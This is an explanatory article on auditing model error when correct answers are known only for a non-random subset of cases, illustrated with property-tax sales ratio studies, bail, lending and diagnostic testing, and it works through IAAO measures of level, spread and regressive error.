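# Auditing model error when correct answers are known only for a selected subset of cases

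## Why errors on checked cases can mislead

Auditing a predictive model means comparing its outputs with correct answers, or labels, to estimate how often it errs, by how much, and on which cases. In many fields, labels exist for only part of the target population (all the cases the audit is meant to cover), and the labelled cases were not chosen at random. The error rate on the labelled cases, even if measured accurately, can then be very different from the error rate on the unlabelled cases.

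A city's valuation model estimates the value of every home, but only the homes that sell have a sale price to compare with the estimate. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. Lenders see repayment only from the applicants they approved. Doctors learn who has a disease by testing, and they choose whom to test.

In machine learning this is the selective labels problem, a name that goes back to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their statement of it, the outcomes on record are themselves a consequence of earlier human decisions, so the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of the population. Bail is their example. A judge also acts on things that never enter the data, and some of those things bear on whether the defendant comes back. (Their own remedy, contraction, exploits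 the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others.)

Other fields met the problem earlier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) notes that diagnostic researchers call it verification bias and trace it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Property assessors have their own version of the problem. The International Association of Assessing Officers, the professional body for officials who value property for tax, warns in its draft *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) that sales are not "randomly selected" from the population in the strict technical sense.

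Missing outcomes can also hide one kind of error more than another. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test an automated system against its loan officers' past decisions. When the system refused a loan that an officer had made, the company knew whether the borrower had repaid, so D'Amour could measure whether the system was too strict. When the system approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to show whether it was too lenient.

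### The term the data leave blank

Let X be the recorded features of a case, f(X) the model's prediction and Y the true answer. Let S equal 1 when the auditor observes Y, and 0 otherwise. Let L equal 1 when the prediction misses Y by more than a stated tolerance, and 0 otherwise, so that the average of L is an error rate. Ulichney and Coston (2026) use essentially this setup in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, with any measure of loss and any fixed predictor, including a language model that assigns scores, because the setup does not depend on how the model works internally.

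The law of total expectation then splits the population error rate in two:

E[L] = E[L | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[L | S = 0] · P(S = 0)

The population error rate equals the error rate on labelled cases times their share of the population, plus the error rate on unlabelled cases times their share. An auditor can compute both shares and the error rate on labelled cases, but cannot determine the error rate on unlabelled cases, E[L | S = 0], from the labelled cases alone.

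An imaginary city has 1,000 homes in two districts. Over the year, 200 sell, and the auditor counts how many of those the model had overvalued by more than 10%.

| | District A (cheaper) | District B (dearer) | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Homes sold | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Share sold | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Sold homes overvalued by more than 10% | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Error rate among sold homes | 40% | 10% | 19% |

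The rate among sold homes is 38 out of 200, or 19%. The formula gives a citywide rate of 0.19 × 0.20 plus the unsold homes' rate × 0.80. The second product is larger unless the unsold homes' rate is below about 5%. The same table of sales is therefore consistent with very different citywide rates. If the model overvalued 9% of the unsold homes, the city's rate is 11% and the sales overstate the problem. If it overvalued 39% of them, the city's rate is 35% and the sales understate it by nearly half.

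Rearranging the formula shows that the discrepancy, the labelled rate minus the population rate, equals the unlabelled share times the difference between the labelled and unlabelled rates. The number of labelled cases matters only through that share. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the 19% runs from about 14% to 24%, but it allows only for random sampling error, as if the 200 homes were a random sample. Ten times as many homes and ten times as many sales, with the same habits of buying and selling, would narrow the interval but not change the discrepancy.

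When few cases are labelled, most of the uncertainty about the overall error rate comes from the unlabelled ones. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied the same identity to people tested and not tested for the coronavirus. By 6 April 2020, health services had tested about 0.5% of the population in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without any assumption about untested people, the range of possible infection rates was more than 98 percentage points wide, even if the tests were treated as error-free. In fact the tests did make errors, mostly by missing infections.

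Outside data can help estimate the outcome rate among untested cases. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the women who had a mammogram were diagnosed with breast cancer. Published statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2%. Since this overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for women with and without a mammogram, it implies a rate of roughly 1% among those without one. The screened women's records could not have supplied that figure because, as Balachandar and colleagues observe of such problems generally, without outside data all of the untested could have the disease or none could.

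### Four kinds of error

A single error rate combines errors that have different causes and harm different people. IAAO divides the accuracy of property valuations into level and uniformity, and measures uniformity in several ways. All of these measures use the assessment ratio, the model's value for a property divided by its sale price. Four kinds of error matter for an audit, and they also occur in models unrelated to property.

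A model has the wrong overall level when its estimates are all too high or all too low. For example, a model that values every home at 110% of its price has only this fault.

Excess spread means that similar cases get very different treatment even when the average is right. If a model values half the homes at 80% of their price and half at 120%, its average ratio is perfect, but every valuation is off by 20%. Some spread is unavoidable because each sale price reflects the preferences of one buyer and one seller.

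Regressive error overvalues low-value cases relative to high-value ones. For example, if a model values a $200,000 home at $230,000 and a $1 million home at $900,000, owners of cheaper homes pay more than their share of property tax. Progressive error undervalues low-value cases relative to high-value ones.

Errors can also be concentrated in a subgroup, such as one neighbourhood, one type of building, or, for a lending model, applicants under 25. The model may do well on average and still be wrong on nearly every case in a small group.

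In the city's figures, the model overvalued 40% of the sold homes in District A and 10% of those in District B. This difference might be subgroup error, with the model missing something peculiar to District A. But District A is also the cheaper district, so the model might instead be overvaluing cheap homes everywhere. Only a comparison of cheap and expensive homes within the same district could separate the two explanations. Counting large overvaluations also doesn't show whether the model's valuations are somewhat too high on average or are right on average but widely spread.

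Selection can distort each of the four without distorting the others. For example, a sample of sales may give a roughly accurate estimate of the level but still hide a regressive pattern if hardly any of the cheapest homes came to market.

### Three kinds of selection

How much an auditor can learn about the unlabelled cases from the labelled ones depends on why the labelled ones have labels. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) sort the possible reasons into three classes, named using terms from the statistics of missing data.

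The way cases are selected for checking may be unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose a hospital tests every patient whose record number ends in 7, whatever their symptoms. Apart from chance differences, the model's error rate will be the same for these patients as for the rest, so the missing labels only make the estimate less precise. Corbin and colleagues call this selection completely at random, and it seldom happens unless someone arranges it.

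Selection may instead be related to error only through recorded features. This would be true of the city's table if, within each district, a home's chance of selling were unrelated to the error in its valuation. The pooled figure of 19% would still be too low, because District A, where the model does worse, has 60% of the homes but only 30% of the sales. But every home's district is on file, so an auditor can reweight the sales by district. In symbols, the condition is that Y is independent of S given X. Ulichney and Coston call it selection on observables and describe it as labelling that is as good as random among cases with the same recorded features. They also note that it can't be tested directly with the data, which makes sense because a test would need the missing labels.

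The hardest kind of selection to handle depends on unrecorded information or on the correct answer itself. A doctor deciding whether to order a test can see how much pain a patient is in and how sick they look, but the dataset records neither. The distribution of the outcome Y then differs between tested and untested patients even when their recorded features X are the same, as Balachandar and colleagues state formally. Selection depends on the answer itself when, for example, a cancer registry records every confirmed tumour but only half of the clean scans.

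The same problem can arise with homes. If owners in District A mostly sell after renovating, but the city's records do not mention renovations, the model gives a renovated home and its shabby neighbour the same value, although buyers would pay more for the renovated one. That value is more likely to be too high for the neighbour, which did not sell, so the true rate in District A would exceed 40%. If owners instead sell mostly when they have run out of money for repairs, the sold homes would be the shabby ones and the true rate would be below 40%. The table is consistent with both possibilities. IAAO gives interior condition and remodelling as examples of characteristics that an assessor may have for the sold homes but not for the population.

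A process's class depends partly on what records are kept. If the city recorded renovations for every home, sold or not, selection in the first story would depend on recorded features, even if owners behaved exactly as before.

Recorded features help only if there are labelled cases to learn from. Overlap is the condition that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of getting a label. Ulichney and Coston call their version positivity and require the selection probability P(S = 1 | X) to stay above a fixed number greater than zero. Both districts satisfy it, at 10% and 35%. Hospitals come close to violating it because they rarely sell, and a category of defendant that judges never release would violate it. An auditor can partly check overlap by looking for kinds of case with few or no labels. Recording more features makes it more believable that nothing important is missing,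 but it also divides the population into narrower types, and eventually some type, such as pre-1920 riverside flats in District A, will have no sales.

### Which measures go wrong, and in which direction

Corbin and colleagues ran simulations to test how each class of selection affects the measures clinical researchers usually report. They generated 10,000 cases at a time, each with two features and a yes-or-no outcome, and gave the model the exact formula for the probability of a positive outcome. The model still made errors because outcomes were partly random, but its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. For example, 30% of the cases it assigned a 30% risk turned out positive. Any distortion in the measures therefore came from selection, not from a bad model.

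In one scenario, a coin toss decided which cases had labels. In two others, selection depended on the features. One favoured hard cases, close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, and the other favoured easy cases, far from it. In the last two, selection depended on the answer. One revealed every negative outcome and half of the positive ones, and the other revealed every positive outcome and half of the negative ones.

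| Measure | All cases | Coin toss | Hard cases favoured | Easy cases favoured | Negatives favoured | Positives favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of positives the model flags) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity (share of negatives it clears) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged cases that are positive) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
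| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity across all thresholds, and it depends on how common positives are.

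When cases were selected by their features, all six measures fell if hard cases dominated and rose if easy ones did. Calibration was unaffected because labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features had the same outcome rates. When cases were selected by their answers, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC held steady, but positive predictive value and AUPRC fell if negatives were over-represented and rose if positives were. The model also appeared to overpredict risk when labels favoured negatives and to underpredict it when they favoured positives, although it did neither.

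The fall to 0.61 comes from hiding half of the positive cases. Of 100 cases that the model flags, 75 are positive and 25 are not. With half of the positives hidden, about 37 remain alongside the same 25, so positives make up about 60% of the flagged cases that still have labels. Sensitivity doesn't change because it is calculated only from positive cases, and hiding half of them at random leaves the proportion flagged the same. Accuracy averages sensitivity and specificity, and it stayed the same only because the two happened to be equal here, as Corbin and colleagues acknowledge. Weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its selection probability restored the true values in all five scenarios, but the researchers had set those probabilities themselves and so knew them exactly.

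Using a model can itself make the checked cases harder than average. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common laboratory tests (hematocrit, troponin I and sodium), then simulated an alert telling doctors to skip a test whenever the model was nearly sure of the result. Skipped tests yield no labels, so the easiest cases drop out of the evaluation. AUROC on the remaining tests underestimated the true figure by up to 20%, which the researchers thought could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that was working as intended. House sales may have the opposite effect. If ordinary homes sell more often than unusual ones, and a valuation model is most accurate on ordinary homes, its error on sold homes will be lower than its error on all homes.

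AUROC was safe in the table's two scenarios where selection involved the answer, but selection there depended only on the answer. Real decisions also depend on the recorded features and on things nobody wrote down, and Schubert and colleagues show how badly AUROC can then fail. Their models take electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, as input. Only some blocked arteries show up on an ECG. The firm diagnosis comes from catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart's arteries, and a patient with an unremarkable ECG mostly gets that procedure because something else has worried the doctor.

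In the simulation, 90% of patients with hidden disease, which doesn't show on an ECG, have some other warning sign, compared with 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Without the sign, they test 5% of those with the quietest ECGs and 90% of those with the most alarming. If 10% of all patients have hidden disease, to take an illustrative figure, then among patients with the quietest ECGs, doctors test 81.5% of those with hidden disease and 13.5% of the others. Hidden disease therefore affects about 40% of the tested patients in this group and 2% of the untested. Among patients with the most alarming ECGs, doctors test 90% with or without the sign, so hidden disease affects 10% of both tested and untested patients. Visible disease affects 5% of the remaining patients with the quietest ECGs and 35% of those with the most alarming. Total risk among tested patients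 is therefore 43.1% for the quietest ECGs and 41.5% for the most alarming, while among untested patients it is 7.2% for the quietest and 41.5% for the most alarming. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank untested patients with the quietest ECGs above those with the most alarming, even though their risk is much lower.

Schubert and colleagues found something similar in real patients. They trained three ECG models on catheterized emergency patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. The models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among untested patients. The two ranges are not fully comparable. Nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in. But the stand-in probably does not explain the whole gap. Models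 trained on the kinds of heart attack an ECG does show scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG looking normal, scored 0.310.

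## Measuring error on the cases with known answers

Property assessors use a sales ratio study to measure error on homes that have sold. An analyst summarises the homes' assessment ratios to find the level, the spread and any regressive or progressive error. The worked examples below come from IAAO's May 2026 draft standard. The same arithmetic works for any model that predicts a positive amount, such as a repair bill. For yes-or-no outcomes, an auditor would check calibration instead.

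### From sales to ratios

The analyst first discards sales whose price is poor evidence of market value, such as a father's discounted sale to his daughter. The home must also be the same at the sale as when the model valued it. If the owner added a second storey between the valuation and the sale, the ratio compares two different buildings, so the analyst adjusts for the change or drops the sale. The analyst also adjusts sale prices for changes in the market. If prices rose 6% between the valuation date and the sale, a sale at $318,000 counts as $300,000.

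For home i, with model value A and adjusted price P, the ratio is:

rᵢ = Aᵢ / Pᵢ

Some ratios will look absurd, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a price or the assessor matched the sale to the wrong parcel. But an extreme ratio can also reflect a serious error by the model, which is what an audit is meant to find. IAAO therefore wants analysts to investigate outliers and correct mistakes before they consider removing any.

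To find outliers, IAAO suggests taking the middle half of the ratios and flagging any ratio that lies beyond either end by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half. Its example has 14 ratios, from 0.611 to 2.500. The middle half runs from 0.830 to 1.225, a width of 0.395, so the upper cut-off is 1.225 + 1.5 × 0.395, or about 1.818. Two ratios, 1.850 and 2.500, exceed it. Removing them cuts the coefficient of dispersion (COD), the usual measure of spread, from 32% to 16%.

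Deleting two of the 14 sales removes 14% of the ratios, which is above IAAO's 10% limit for samples under 30 but within the 20% it allows in the most extreme cases. IAAO also advises taking logarithms before looking for outliers, because ratios usually have a long upper tail, but the example uses the raw ratios. With logarithms, the upper cut-off rises to about 2.19, only the 2.500 ratio is removed, and the COD is 22%. The same 14 sales can give a COD of 32%, 22% or 16%, depending on how the analyst chooses to handle outliers before calculating any result. IAAO asks analysts to report what they removed and why, to trim only once, and not to use arbitrary cut-offs such as 0.5 and 1.5.

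### Level and spread

Five homes are enough to show the main calculations. Values and prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Home | Model's value | Sale price | Ratio | Distance from median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 325 | 1.154 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 520 | 480 | 1.083 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 250 | 240 | 1.042 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 438 | 0.913 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 700 | 850 | 0.824 | 0.218 |
| Total | 2,245 | 2,333 | 5.016 | 0.500 |

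The median ratio, M, is the middle one when the ratios stand in order (with an even number, the average of the middle two). Here it is 1.042. The mean ratio is 5.016 / 5 = 1.003. The weighted mean divides total value by total price:

Weighted mean = ΣAᵢ / ΣPᵢ = 2,245 / 2,333 = 0.962

The model's level is 4% too high, about right or 4% too low, depending on the measure. The median and the mean count every home equally, while the weighted mean weights homes by price, which gives home 5 more than a third of the weight. IAAO prefers the median for judging a model's performance because a few extreme ratios barely move it, and the weighted mean for estimating the total value of a tax base, for example when a state distributes school funding.

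The COD is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median:

COD = 100 × (Σ|rᵢ − M| / n) / M

For the five homes, the average distance from the median is 0.500 / 5 = 0.100, and dividing by the median of 1.042 gives a COD of 9.6%. Because the COD measures distance from the median and not from 1, it doesn't measure whether the model's values are too high or too low overall. A model that valued every home at exactly half its price would have a COD of zero.

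### Error that changes with value

In the five-home table, the most expensive home has the lowest ratio, which hints at regressive error. The oldest and simplest check is the price-related differential (PRD):

PRD = mean ratio / weighted mean ratio = 1.003 / 0.962 = 1.042

If a model undervalues expensive homes, the weighted mean falls further than the mean, and the PRD rises above 1. Progressive error, the opposite pattern, lowers the PRD below 1. One table in the draft inverts the ratio, but the draft's results follow the formula used here. IAAO treats a PRD between 0.98 and 1.03 as a sign of good equity. The PRD for the five homes is above that range, on the regressive side.

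The Lincoln Institute (2024), an American land-policy research body, warns that a few very expensive properties can produce a false sign of regressivity. Home 5 shows that one sale can decide the result, since the PRD of the other four homes is 1.006.

Price-related bias (PRB) comes from a regression, which fits a straight line through the homes. IAAO's draft defines it in words, which in symbols amount to:

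(rᵢ − M) / M = a + PRB × log₂(Vᵢ) + error

Vᵢ = ½Pᵢ + ½(Aᵢ / M)

The left side is how far a home's ratio lies from the median, as a proportion of the median. V is a proxy for the home's true value, calculated by averaging the sale price with the model's value after dividing the latter by M to put the two on the same scale. Since log₂ V rises by one whenever V doubles, the PRB is the change in the ratio, as a proportion of the median, for each doubling of value. A PRB of −0.03 means that ratios fall by 3% of the median when value doubles. IAAO recommends a PRB between −0.05 and 0.05 and considers anything beyond ±0.10 unacceptable.

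The sales of the five homes don't show whether the valuations are regressive or progressive. The PRB is −0.13, which would be strongly regressive, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.43 to 0.16.

A third family of measures adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Number the homes from cheapest to dearest by sale price. The Gini coefficient of prices is:

G = 2Σ(i × Pᵢ) / (n × ΣPᵢ) − (n + 1) / n

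Putting the model's values into the same formula, with the homes still in price order, gives a concentration index, C. If the model spreads value across cheap and expensive homes as the market does, C equals G. The Kakwani Index is C − G, and the Modified Kakwani Index (MKI) is C / G. Regressive error makes the Kakwani Index negative and the MKI less than 1. For the five homes, G is 0.236 and C is 0.186, so the Kakwani Index is −0.050 and the MKI is 0.79. According to IAAO, some practitioners look for an MKI between 0.95 and 1.05, or between 0.90 and 1.10 where ratios vary more.

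The newest measure is the Vertical Equity Indicator (VEI), which IAAO proposes as its main test. "Vertical equity" is the assessors' term for treating cheap and expensive property alike. The analyst sorts the homes by V, the same average the PRB uses, and divides them into equal groups: halves for 20 to 50 sales, quarters for 51 to 500 and tenths for more. Then:

VEI = 100 × (median ratio of top group − median ratio of bottom group) / M

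A negative VEI suggests regressive error, and a positive one suggests progressive error. Values from -10% to 10% are within tolerance. The method needs at least 20 sales, so it can't produce a VEI for the five homes.

The draft's formula for V in the VEI contains a misprint. It reads 0.50 × price + (value / median ratio), but the second term should also be multiplied by 0.50. The accompanying text specifies equal weights, and the draft's worked figures are consistent with that. For a home that sold for $372,000 and that the model valued at $199,200, equal weights give $300,776, which appears in the draft's results. The formula as printed would give about $415,600.

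### One sample, different verdicts

IAAO also runs the full set of measures on 54 residential sales, with prices from $237,000 to $1,289,000.

| Measure | Result | Confidence interval | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 0.868 | 0.787 to 0.984 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| COD | 24.7% | 21.9% to 28.6% | 5% to 15% |
| PRD | 0.993 | not given | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| PRB | 0.187 | 0.067 to 0.308 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
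| VEI | 48.5% | see below | −10% to 10% |

The PRB's interval is at 95% confidence, and the others are at 90%. The PRD is well within its range, but the PRB and the VEI are far outside theirs, on the progressive side.

The median ratios, from the lowest-value quarter of homes to the highest, are 0.728, 0.862, 0.754 and 1.149. The VEI is therefore (1.149 − 0.728) / 0.868, or 48.5%. To check whether chance could explain this difference, IAAO compares the 90% confidence intervals for the bottom quarter (0.643 to 0.848) and the top quarter (1.000 to 1.248). The gap between the intervals is 0.152, or 17.6% of the overall median. IAAO calls this percentage the VEI significance, and the sample fails because it exceeds 10%. The test requires stronger evidence of a difference than the 90% level might suggest, because two such intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct comparison of the groups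 would find a difference.

How can the PRD pass the same sales? A little algebra shows what it responds to:

Weighted mean = mean ratio + covariance(ratio, price) / mean price

So the PRD equals 1 whenever ratios and sale prices are uncorrelated. The PRB and the VEI also test whether ratios rise with value, but they define value differently, giving the model's own estimate half the weight. If the analyst instead sorts the 54 homes by sale price alone, the bottom quarter's median ratio is 0.816 and the top quarter's is 1.034. The VEI falls to 25%, the two intervals overlap, and the sample passes. If the analyst sorts by the model's value alone, the VEI is 54%. The MKI, which uses price order, is about 1.07, outside the tighter of its two ranges but inside the looser one.

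Sorting by sale price makes error look more regressive than it is, because price is a noisy measure of value. Sorting by the model's estimate makes error look less regressive than it is. The IAAO averages the price and the estimate to reduce the bias.

A single expensive sale also affects the PRD here, as it did with the five homes. The most expensive of the 54 sales has a ratio of 0.733 and 2.4 times the average weight. Without it, the PRD drops from 0.993 to 0.988, which is slightly further in the progressive direction but still within tolerance.

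The PRB assumes that the ratio changes steadily with each doubling of value, but in this sample the third quarter's median ratio is lower than the second's, and most of the difference is in the top quarter. The VEI compares only the lowest and highest value groups, so it would be zero for a model that valued the cheapest and most expensive homes correctly but overvalued everything in between. IAAO recommends plotting the median ratio of every group, which would reveal both patterns.

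For these 54 sales, the measures differ more in the size of the error they indicate than in its direction. The MKI is above 1, the PRB and the VEI are positive, and the PRD is slightly below 1, all of which suggest progressive error. The PRD is so close to 1, however, that an auditor who reported only that measure would have missed the error.

### When a bad result justifies action

A median ratio of 0.868 lies outside the tolerance of 0.90 to 1.10, but IAAO would not count it as a failure, because a sample's median can miss the range by chance. IAAO places the burden of proof on the agency, which should order a correction only if the whole confidence interval, normally at 90% confidence, lies outside the tolerance.

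The interval for the median needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With more than 30 sales, the analyst calculates j = 1.645 × √n / 2, adds 0.5 if n is even, and rounds up. The analyst then counts j ratios down and j up from the middle of the ordered list to find the ends of the interval. For 54 sales, j is 7, so the interval runs from the 21st ratio (0.787) to the 34th (0.984). Smaller samples need a table based on the binomial distribution.

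IAAO illustrates the rule with three results:

| Median ratio | Confidence interval | Does it overlap 90% to 110%? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 86% to 101% | Yes | None |
| 88% | 81% to 95% | Yes | None |
| 84% | 79% to 88% | No | Correction |

The correction may be a revaluation of every property or a single factor that raises or lowers all values in a class of property. With a median of 84%, the factor is 1 / 0.84, or about 1.19. Applying a factor corrects the level but leaves the spread unchanged, so IAAO prefers revaluation when uniformity is the problem.

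By this rule, the 54 sales pass the test for level because the interval extends above 0.90. They fail the test for spread because the COD's entire interval lies above 15%, and they also fail the VEI test.

COD tolerances vary with how hard a type of property is to value. The Vermont Department of Taxes lists the current IAAO ranges, and the 2026 draft would change several of them.

| Type of property | Current COD range | Range in the 2026 draft |
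|---|---|---|
| Newer or more uniform homes | 5% to 10% | 4% to 10% |
| Older or more varied homes | 5% to 15% | 5% to 15% |
| Rural, seasonal or manufactured homes | 5% to 20% | 10% to 20% |
| Vacant land | 5% to 25% | 10% to 20%, or 10% to 30% in rural areas |

The ranges have a lower limit because a very small spread can be a sign that the analyst trimmed too many outliers or that the assessor moved the assessed values of sold homes towards their sale prices (sales chasing).

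Requiring the interval to lie entirely outside the tolerance protects assessors who have few or erratic sales. For the five homes, the 90% interval around the median runs from 0.83 to 1.15, past the tolerance at both ends. Those sales could not justify a correction, but they don't show that the level is right either. An auditor who records such a sample as "passed" instead of "not enough evidence to tell" is misreporting it.

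IAAO acknowledges that the protection also has the perverse effect of helping jurisdictions with poor valuations. Their ratios are more scattered, which widens the interval and makes the test harder to fail. A small town with erratic valuations might escape correction indefinitely while a large city with better ones receives an order.

For the COD, IAAO offers a test without this flaw. The analyst multiplies the maximum permitted COD by a tolerance factor that depends on the number of sales but not on their scatter:

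Tolerance factor = √(χ² / (n − 1))

Here χ² is the value that a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. For 30 sales the factor is 1.21, so a maximum of 20% becomes a cut-off of 24.2%. For 54 sales and a maximum of 15%, the cut-off is about 17.4%, compared with the 24.7% in IAAO's example. The calculation assumes that the ratios follow a normal distribution. The 54 ratios in the example do not, but 24.7% is above the cut-off by a wide margin.

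The best way to improve the estimate of the level is to gather more evidence. The analyst can include earlier sales, with prices adjusted to the valuation date, or verify sales that the office rejected only because nobody had time to check them. The analyst can also merge similar groups of property, and an agency can commission independent appraisals of unsold homes.

If none of this is possible and the median stays outside the tolerance, IAAO lets the agency lower the confidence level by five percentage points a year, to a minimum of 70%. This narrows the interval, but even at 70% confidence, the interval for the 54 sales would run from 0.80 to 0.94 and still overlap the tolerance.

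The other option is to act after five consecutive years of medians outside the range. IAAO justifies this by putting the probability that such a jurisdiction complies at less than 5%, but the reasoning is loose. If the true level were exactly on the edge of the range, each year's median would have about an even chance of falling outside, so the probability of five misses in a row would be about 3%. That is the probability that a borderline jurisdiction misses five times, which is different from the probability that a jurisdiction with five misses complies. The calculation also treats the years as independent, which is doubtful if the same model, with the same faults, produced the values each year. Five consecutive misses are still good grounds for action, but the 5% figure shouldn't be treated as precise.

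### Comparing districts and types of property

A citywide median can hide errors concentrated in one district, such as District A in the imaginary city, where the model overvalued far more homes than elsewhere. Analysts therefore repeat the study within strata, such as neighbourhoods, age bands or types of building. IAAO advises choosing strata that match the factors in the valuation model, and splitting on more than one factor at a time when looking for problems. Each split leaves fewer sales per group, so the intervals widen.

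IAAO says each stratum's level should be within 5% of the overall level, and again treats uncertain cases as compliant. In its example, the median ratio is 1.01 for a whole market area, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.05. One neighbourhood has a median of 0.85, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.94. The neighbourhood's median is 16% lower, but it complies because the nearest ends of the intervals, 0.94 and 0.98, are only about 4% apart.

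That is a poor rule for deciding where to look next, though it may be reasonable for deciding whether to order a revaluation. An auditor would want to investigate that neighbourhood first. Rank-based tests can help with this choice. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether one group's ratios tend to be higher than another's, and the Kruskal–Wallis test does the same for three or more groups. Neither assumes normally distributed ratios.

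### Which version of the standard applies

The VEI is still a proposal. IAAO (2025) released for comment a complete rewrite of its 2013 standard, with the VEI as the main test of vertical equity. According to IAAO's summary of the revisions (2026), respondents objected to the lack of alternatives to the VEI, and the second draft added comparisons with the PRB, the MKI and the PRD but kept the VEI as the test of compliance. IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed* (2026) invited comments on the second draft until 31 May and kept the 2013 standard as the recommended guidance until the board approves a final text.

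The debate continued into the summer. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 24–25 July show that the committee was preparing a third draft and that the board agreed the VEI should be the preferred measure, though assessors may use others. The 2013 standard was still in force at that time. Auditors can calculate the VEI now, but they should label it a draft measure and report the PRD and the PRB beside it.

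## Telling regressive error from noise in the ground truth

A sale price is the best evidence an auditor has of a home's true value, but it also reflects luck and bargaining. That noise can make a fair model look regressive when the auditor sorts homes by price. But a model that works from limited records really does overvalue cheap homes, even if its values are right on average. In both cases, assessment ratios fall as prices rise. An auditor can address the noise with a better test, but addressing the error from limited records requires better data or a different way of sharing the tax.

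### How a fair model can look regressive

*Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) gives the example of two identical neighbouring homes, each worth $100,000. One sells for $105,000 because its seller bargains well, and the other for $95,000 because its buyer does. If the assessor correctly values both at $100,000, their ratios of assessed value to sale price are 0.95 and 1.05. The home that sold for more looks undervalued and the other looks overvalued, although the assessor made no mistake.

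The same thing happens across a whole city. Let v be the logarithm of a home's true value and p the logarithm of its price:

p = v + u

Here u is noise, unrelated to v. Suppose the model's values are exactly proportional to true values. The log of the model's value, a, then equals v plus a constant, which doesn't affect the slope and can be set to zero. The log ratio is a − p = −u, and regressing it on log price gives:

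Slope = cov(−u, v + u) / var(v + u) = −var(u) / (var(v) + var(u))

The slope is negative whenever prices contain noise, because the same u raises the price and lowers the ratio. Suppose log value has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of homes are worth between 61% and 165% of the typical home, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 10% of value. The slope is then −0.01 / (0.25 + 0.01), or about −0.04, so ratios appear to fall by 2.6% each time the price doubles.

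The bias depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of values. In a suburb of similar homes, where log value has a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same noise gives a slope of −0.20. An auditor who compared neighbourhoods by this slope could therefore rank the most uniform ones as the most regressive, even if the model was not regressive in any of them.

Economists call this attenuation bias, and in property assessment they usually cite Kochin and Parks (1982), in *Vertical Equity in Real Estate Assessment*. The Kochin–Parks test turns the regression round, with price on the left and the model's value on the right. That works if the model's values contain no noise of their own. But suppose a = v + e, where e is random error in the model, unrelated to v and u. The slope of the log ratio on the log of the model's value is then:

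Slope = var(e) / (var(v) + var(e))

This slope is positive, about +0.04 when e has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a fair model now looks progressive. Berry credits this objection to Kennedy's *On an Unfair Appraisal of Vertical Equity in Real Estate Assessment* (1984).

The choice of regression can reverse an audit's conclusion. *Vertical Inequity in the Taxation of Real Property* compared several tests on one 1991 sample of owner-occupied homes in Miami. Four of them, including IAAO's, indicated regressive error, while the Kochin–Parks test and a later one by Clapp indicated progressive error.

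Running the regression both ways is still useful because the biases have known directions. If u and e are unrelated to each other and to true value, regressing on price can only bias the slope downward, and regressing on the model's value can only bias it upward. A negative slope on the model's value is therefore good evidence of regressive error, and a positive slope on price is good evidence of progressive error. When the slope is negative on price and positive on the model's value, the two regressions don't establish whether the error is regressive or progressive.

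### Why a model with limited records overvalues cheap homes

Now suppose that prices contain no noise but the assessor's records are incomplete. The records might include floor area and age but omit a rotten roof or a new kitchen. The best the model can do is predict the average value of homes with the same records. Write w for the part of value that the records miss:

v = a + w

At each predicted value, w averages zero. Homes that the model values at a given amount really are worth that amount on average, taking averages in logs. But the error, a − v, equals −w, and regressing it on true value gives:

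Slope = −var(w) / var(v) = −(1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in value that the model explains. Amornsiripanitch (2021) derives this result in *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?* for the regressions that assessors commonly use. With an R² of 0.8, the slope is −0.2, so a home worth half as much as another has a ratio about 15% higher on average.

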